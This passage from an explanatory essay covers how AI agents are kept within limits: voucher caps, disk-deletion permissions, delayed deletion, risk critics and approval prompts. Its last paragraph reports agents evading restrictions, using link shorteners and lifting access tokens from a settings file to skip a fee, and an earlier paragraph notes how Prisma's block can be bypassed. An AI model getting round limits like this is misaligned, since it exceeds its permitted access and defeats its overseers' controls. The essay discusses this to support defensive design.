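There is little evidence on how often agents make payment mistakes. POLAR's tests used simulated bookings and returns, so they don't measure lost money. Even basic classification of tools can be difficult. Sufi declined to rate two Stripe tools, one for setting up recipients and one for converting currencies, because there wasn't enough evidence of what they did.

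### How hard limits and learned constraints divide the work

Meituan's customer-service agent illustrates how the two kinds of limit can work together. A simple counter could have enforced its 30% limit on vouchers exactly, by refusing any further ones. Without a penalty in training, the agent offered vouchers in 38.8% of dialogues, so the counter would have refused about 23% of its offers, regardless of which customers most deserved one. Constrained training brought the rate down to 30.8%, so the counter would have refused only about 3%, and the agent's training would have largely determined which customers received vouchers.

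The same division works for the storage agent, which can't do its task without permission to delete disks. A narrow permission could keep the agent out of the live database's account, but in the account it is supposed to clean, the permission would cover shared disks as well as abandoned ones. The agent has to tell them apart, and constrained training can make it better at this.

Delayed deletion then lets owners reverse some of the remaining mistakes. Suppose training reduces the share of tasks in which the agent deletes needed data to 1%, and owners notice 95% of those mistakes while recovery is still possible. Permanent losses would occur in 0.05% of tasks, half of the one-in-a-thousand limit. Testing also becomes easier, since confirming a 1% rate takes about 300 clean runs instead of the nearly 3,000 needed to confirm 0.1%. The developer still has to measure how quickly owners notice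 mistakes, and a two-day delay would do almost nothing to protect a disk that its owner uses once a quarter.

A longer delay costs more because someone has to keep paying for the deleted disks. A risk critic could help by setting the length of the delay. A disk with no sign of recent use might stay recoverable for a week, and one with signs that the deletion may be a mistake for 100 days. An error by the critic would then usually shorten the recovery period rather than eliminate it.

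Approvals could use the critic's estimates in a similar way. At 1.6 approval requests per task, users will probably stop reading the requests. The system could let the safest calls through and ask about those with the highest risk, but if the critic wrongly scored a call as safe, the user would have no chance to object. For a few operations, asking every time is better. When Prisma's database software detects an agent, it blocks its most destructive commands until a person explicitly consents. That rule needs no estimate of harm, but it covers only Prisma's own commands, so an agent with the database password could send the same deletion directly to the database.

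Agents do look for ways around limits. Anthropic found that Claude had used link-shortening services to get around a restriction on its web tool. During one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 found that some public data required a fee, took access tokens from a settings file that the website sent to browsers, and used them to query the server directly. Ordinary training can encourage this behavior, because an agent rewarded only for finishing a task gains nothing by stopping at a barrier. A hard limit is therefore most reliable when it is built into the service that holds the data or money, since every route must pass through that service. Developers can also penalize the attempt itself during training, to discourage the agent from searching for a way around the limit even when the limit holds.
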